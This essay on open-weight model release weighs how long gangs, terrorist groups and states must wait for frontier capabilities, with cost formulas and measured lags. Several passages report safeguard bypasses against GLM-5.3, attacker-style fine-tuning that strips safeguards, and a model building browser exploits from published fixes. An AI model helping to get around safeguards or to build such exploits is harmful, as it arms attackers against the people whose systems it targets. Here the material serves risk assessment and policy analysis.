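Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But someone with $1,000 in 2021 could train a much better program, and someone with $1 million could train a better one still.

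Suppose a model can help with a cyberattack once it performs above a certain level. The richest developer reaches that level first, a mid-sized company some years later, and an individual later still. By then, the richest developer's models are far above it. Although everyone eventually gets the ability, whoever spends the most stays ahead. In practice the lead can even grow, because the richest developers keep increasing their budgets and no longer publish their best methods.

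The lead stops mattering for a task once models can do it about as well as it can be done. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much from a better one. Some dangerous skills may have a similar ceiling. If a model can already guide a novice through every step of making a pathogen, a stronger model adds little for that novice, so an attacker whose model is years behind would be at little disadvantage.

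Some dangerous models take little compute to train. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about 1e20 FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Withholding the weights of a model that small delays hardly anyone, because a university group could train another.

### The wait if nobody publishes

Suppose that every developer withheld its weights. An actor with a budget B would then have to wait for the cost of a model, C, to fall to B. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, it is C ÷ r^t after t years. Setting that equal to B and solving for t gives

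t = ln(C/B) ÷ ln(r)

An actor with $5 million would have to wait 4.2 years to train a model that now costs $500 million if costs fall threefold a year, 3.3 years if they fall fourfold and 2 years if they fall tenfold.

The wait depends on the logarithm of the budget, so it is fairly insensitive to the budget's exact size. At r = 4, an actor who doubles its budget shortens the wait by six months. Uncertainty about how much money a ransomware gang has therefore matters little, and the value of r matters much more.

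The older evidence suggests that r is between three and four. In the figures Pilz and colleagues collected, the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for a fixed image-recognition score every nine months. Multiplied together, those rates make r about 3.6. The ImageNet price fell from $1,000 to $5 in four years, which makes r about 3.8. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing for GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which makes r about 3.2. Epoch AI currently assumes that methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, which makes r about four.

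Costs may now be falling faster, judging by recent language models. GPT-4 would have cost around $80 million to train at cloud prices in March 2023. DeepSeek trained V3, a better model, 21 months later for $5.6 million of computing, which makes r at least 4.6. By the same cost formula, Grok 4's final run cost $940 million, and Kimi K3's cost between $36 million and $94 million a year later if reinforcement learning doubled the pre-training cost. That makes r between 10 and 26.

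The higher figure isn't safe to plan on, though, because xAI may have trained Grok 4 wastefully and Moonshot may have learned from the outputs of American models. A gang working alone would also lack Moonshot's engineers and experience.

The value of r also depends on what other developers reveal. Most of it comes from better methods, which a gang gets only if somebody publishes or leaks them. OpenAI described GPT-2's design in detail in 2019 and said almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Many of the efficient methods available to outsiders today come from DeepSeek and Moonshot, which publish them alongside their weights. If no methods were published or leaked, an outsider would benefit only from cheaper chips. At that rate, 1.35-fold a year, the wait in the $500 million example would be about 15 years. AI systems that do research could raise r, though their owners would benefit first.

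The table applies the formula to a model trained with 1e27 FLOP, about the size of the newest American models that have rough public estimates. That is twice Grok 4's total, so the computing, including experiments, would cost at least $8.2 billion. The budgets are guesses: half of the Islamic State's reserve, about what Aum Shinrikyo spent on its sarin factory, half of North Korea's thefts in 2025, and a fifth of a $10 billion fortune.

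| Actor | Budget for computing | Wait at r = 3 | At r = 4 | At r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State | $5 million | 6.7 years | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
| Large ransomware gang, al-Shabaab or a sect like Aum | $25 million | 5.3 years | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| North Korea | $1 billion | 1.9 years | 1.5 years | 11 months |
| Very rich individual | $2 billion | 1.3 years | 1 year | 7 months |

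These waits are underestimates for every actor except the rich individual, because the formula assumes that the actor can rent chips at the market price and hire people who know how to use them. Even on the fastest assumption, a gang would wait two and a half years for a model equal to today's. At r = 4, it would get one in early 2031.

For countries that cannot buy chips freely, it makes more sense to count chips than dollars. A training run of 1e27 FLOP would take about 150,000 H100s for 8.6 months, which is the longest run worth doing. Better methods cut the number of chips needed about threefold a year. At that rate, the 87,500 H100-equivalents in G42's first licence would be enough for a run started about six months from now. Russia would need to wait 17 months if it has 31,500 chips, and 29 months if it has only the 10,500 that can be traced to known machines and shipments. North Korea,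 with 1,300 smuggled chips, would wait more than four years, far longer than you would expect from the money it has stolen. These estimates may be too short because they leave out experiments, or too long because they assume that nobody smuggles in any more chips.

The formula is irrelevant for China's leading companies because they already train models that are months behind the frontier. More smuggled or domestic chips would shorten that lag.

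### How far behind the published models are

Pilz and colleagues first assume that an actor can use only the models it trains, but drop the assumption later in the paper. It fails because some developers publish their weights. An actor that cannot yet train a model with a given ability gets that ability when it can afford to train one or when somebody publishes an equal one, whichever comes first. For a gang, training is about four years away and an equal open model is about half a year away. Withholding weights therefore delays nearly everyone in the table by however long open models lag behind closed ones, provided strong developers keep publishing.

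*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent measurement. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author, compared the date when each open model's weights became public with the date when a closed model that scored as well on an Artificial Analysis index first went on sale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, matched a Claude model released 64 days earlier. The original K3 was 95 days behind at release, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

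By 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind because a month had passed without a better open model. The lag grows daily and drops when the next strong open model comes out, so the lag measured on a model's release day is the shortest an attacker using that model will face. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for a middle way between open and closed release, describes the same pattern in early 2025. OpenAI and DeepSeek released comparable models, new closed models pulled ahead within months, and an update to R1 then closed most of the gap.

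Lags in hacking are longer. In July, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could solve to ones that need ten years of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. On longer simulated attacks against whole networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

In October, Epoch AI measured GLM-5.3 as six to seven months behind the closed frontier on a combined index of hacking tests, based on when a closed model first reached GLM-5.3's score. On general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

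Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, put the gap at about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It fitted trend lines to data from METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task, in human working time, each model can complete about half the time. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy, but the result is close to Epoch AI's, which was reached by a different method.

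| Measured by | What | Best open model tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December |
| Epoch AI | general index | average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | length of tasks | trend across models | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | general | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | nine tests in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| AISI | hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
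| Epoch AI | hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of test explains much of the spread. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call it a mistake to measure the gap over several years with one fixed set of tests, since "every benchmark is a product of a particular era". Old, easy tests make the gap look small. Developers can also train towards well-known tests, which may be why CAISI found a much longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro than DeepSeek did. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter, *Import AI 465*, that K3 has a brittleness that suggests it was also tuned to the benchmarks.

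Other errors make open models look weaker than they are in an attacker's hands. AISI did not tune its methods to the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Open models are also cheaper to run. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. Repetition helps with short tasks that a weaker model sometimes solves, but not with a step it never gets past.

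All these methods date a closed model from its public release, but as Raschka also mentions, a company may have had the ability in private for some time before. The true gap between laboratories may therefore be longer than the table suggests. The gap for attackers is about what the table shows, since a gang cannot use a model that OpenAI is still testing.

The delay also depends on the attacker's hardware. The strongest open models run on racks of servers, so a lone person with a gaming computer has to wait for an equally good small model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for such a computer match the frontier within a year. So the delay for an isolated individual is perhaps twice as long as for a gang that rents servers.

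### What defenders can do with the time

A six-month delay has little value if nobody uses it. Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious actors. They recommend that developers tell governments about any dangerous abilities they find, and that the strongest models be used for defence first.

Anthropic came close to running an experiment along these lines in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 arrived with similar skills about five months later. In the Anthropic team's simulated tests, simple techniques that failed against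 Claude got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

Anthropic has an interest in the comparison because it sells the closed alternative and chose the restricted release. The number of flaws found is also a measure of effort, but finding flaws protects people only when someone fixes them and installs the fixes on the affected machines.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) shows how attackers could use AI to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. Firefox is open source, so Mozilla's repairs appear in its public code before they reach users in an update. A team from Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 those published repairs. The model worked out which flaw each one fixed and built attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. A user only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files on the computer.

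Publishing a fix for a software flaw helps quick attackers until users install it. A five-month head start is probably enough for a browser that updates itself, but it may not help a hospital at all if nobody has updated its software for years.

The Next Web reports a disagreement about whether open models make up for this by also helping defenders. Clem Delangue heads Hugging Face, which defended itself with an open model in July. He says a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, replies that attackers move faster. A ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. Both can be right, because Hugging Face employs people who can set up an AI model during an attack and most hospitals do not.

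A delay of the same length helps less in biology, because defences take longer to build. A developer can repair software in days and send the repair to every user, but there is no comparable way to make a population immune to a new pathogen. Pilz and colleagues note that a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a biological agent designed with a weaker model. They suggest controlling what an attacker needs besides advice, by screening orders for synthetic DNA and restricting some laboratory equipment. Governments would need years to do that well, which is a reason to want a delay of years rather than six months.

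### Judging a release by what it adds

The policy debate has mostly been about marginal risk, meaning the danger that a published model adds beyond what people can already do. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, compared open models with closed ones and with older tools such as search engines. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions and advised the government to keep monitoring. That conclusion was fairly easy to reach because the best open models at the time were weak at dangerous tasks.

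OpenAI applied the test to its own gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, before releasing it as the company's first open-weight language model in over five years. Its researchers fine-tuned the model, as an attacker would, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, then compared it with models already on the market. It was weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company did not consider highly dangerous in either field. It was slightly ahead of existing open models in some biology tests, but not by enough to matter much overall. OpenAI counted these results in favour of releasing it.

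This is a much better procedure than testing the model as shipped, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. Its weakness is the comparison with other open models. Each developer finds that its model adds only a little to the strongest ones already available and publishes it, which raises the baseline for the next developer. A long series of releases can therefore take open models from harmless to dangerous even though each one passes the test.

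In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed that open models able to give real help to bioterrorists would cause something like 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. Expected figures like this come mostly from unlikely disasters. For example, a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills ten million people would produce the same figure. If his guess is right, a four-month delay would save about 33,000 lives in expectation, and a four-year delay would save 400,000.

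Greenblatt's number is a guess based on very little data, and nobody has publicly tied a biological attack to an open model. He also did not call for a ban, because he thought open models might reduce even larger dangers from AI, partly by letting outsiders study them. But his estimate shows why people who fear biological attacks care about a delay of months, while people who think mainly about ransomware often don't. Lambert thinks publishing Claude Mythos in April would only have accelerated existing trouble, but he is writing about software, which people can repair.

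The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, notes that AI developers and government testing institutes now treat a major AI-assisted attack, whether cyber, chemical or biological, as a credible concern. The paper traces how mistakes by developers, governments and the companies that distribute models could contribute to one, and it makes nine falsifiable predictions. Including distributors is useful because most people who run an open model get it from a platform or a cloud company. Those companies can refuse to host versions whose safeguards someone has removed, though they cannot stop copying elsewhere.

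The Next Web reports that the White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but that it apparently does not yet cover open ones. The underlying reason, according to Clark, is that most ideas for governing AI assume a small number of companies that can monitor their customers and close accounts, and no company controls access to a published model in this way. Clark's employer has an interest in the matter, but his point holds regardless.

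Export controls still affect open models only because running them takes chips. Forty H100s are enough to run a copy of Kimi K3, and neither a gang nor North Korea would have much trouble getting those. The controls limit how many copies an actor can run at once and its ability to train its own model, so they do a good deal to hinder Russia's ambitions but almost nothing to stop someone from using one downloaded model for a single attack.

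### One company's restraint

The strongest objection to withholding weights is that one company cannot achieve anything by doing it alone. If Anthropic withholds its weights and Moonshot publishes an equal model three months later, threat actors end up with the same capabilities, and Anthropic has given up whatever benefits openness would have brought it.

Groups that cannot train a frontier model, such as gangs, sects and armed groups, have only the capabilities of the best published model. A company adds to those capabilities only when it publishes a better model, and the groups then get the new capabilities sooner by however long they would otherwise have waited for them.

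According to Raschka's figures, the best closed model on sale on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the index, and the best open one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. If Anthropic had published Fable 5.2's weights that day, it would have raised the best open score by 31 points, to a level open models would otherwise have taken months to reach. Amazon had published the weights of its Ergo model two days earlier, but Ergo scored only 323, so on this index it offered nothing new to anyone willing to use a Chinese model such as K3.1 Pro.

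The same calculation works for Moonshot. Without K3.1 Pro and the other Chinese models, the floor in December would have been Ergo, which was about six months behind the frontier, instead of K3.1 Pro, which was three months behind. Chinese publication therefore moved every actor who cannot train a model forward by roughly three months. Anthropic's restraint delayed them by about as long, so each company can truthfully say that its own decision moves the date by only a few months.

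If all the companies withheld their weights, a gang would wait about four years, as in the formula, instead of half a year. Each company's contribution to that delay looks too small to matter on its own. This partly supports the objection, since restraint by a few American companies does not produce a four-year delay. The argument for giving up on withholding also gets stronger each time a company accepts it.

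Withholding weights also lets a company publish them later if the model turns out to be harmless or others have overtaken it, whereas nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have copied. This option matters most when the danger is uncertain, as it usually is at release, because testers keep finding new abilities in models for months afterwards.

Each strong open model is a finished tool, but it also gives actors with some skill, a modest budget and little computing power a new starting point for further training. Pre-training is the expensive part of making a model, and an open model comes with that already paid for. DeepSeek made R1, and Z.ai made GLM-5.3, by training an existing base model further. A gang is unlikely to manage that, but North Korea might, and Russian developers already routinely adapt foreign models.

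The delay gained when one company withholds its weights could change quickly, because it depends on what a handful of publishers release. If Beijing restricted foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, as it has reportedly considered doing, the capability available to everyone would rise much more slowly. Anthropic, Google or OpenAI could then delay a gang by well over three months by withholding its weights. K3.1 Pro would remain available to everyone, whatever the companies or Beijing decided.
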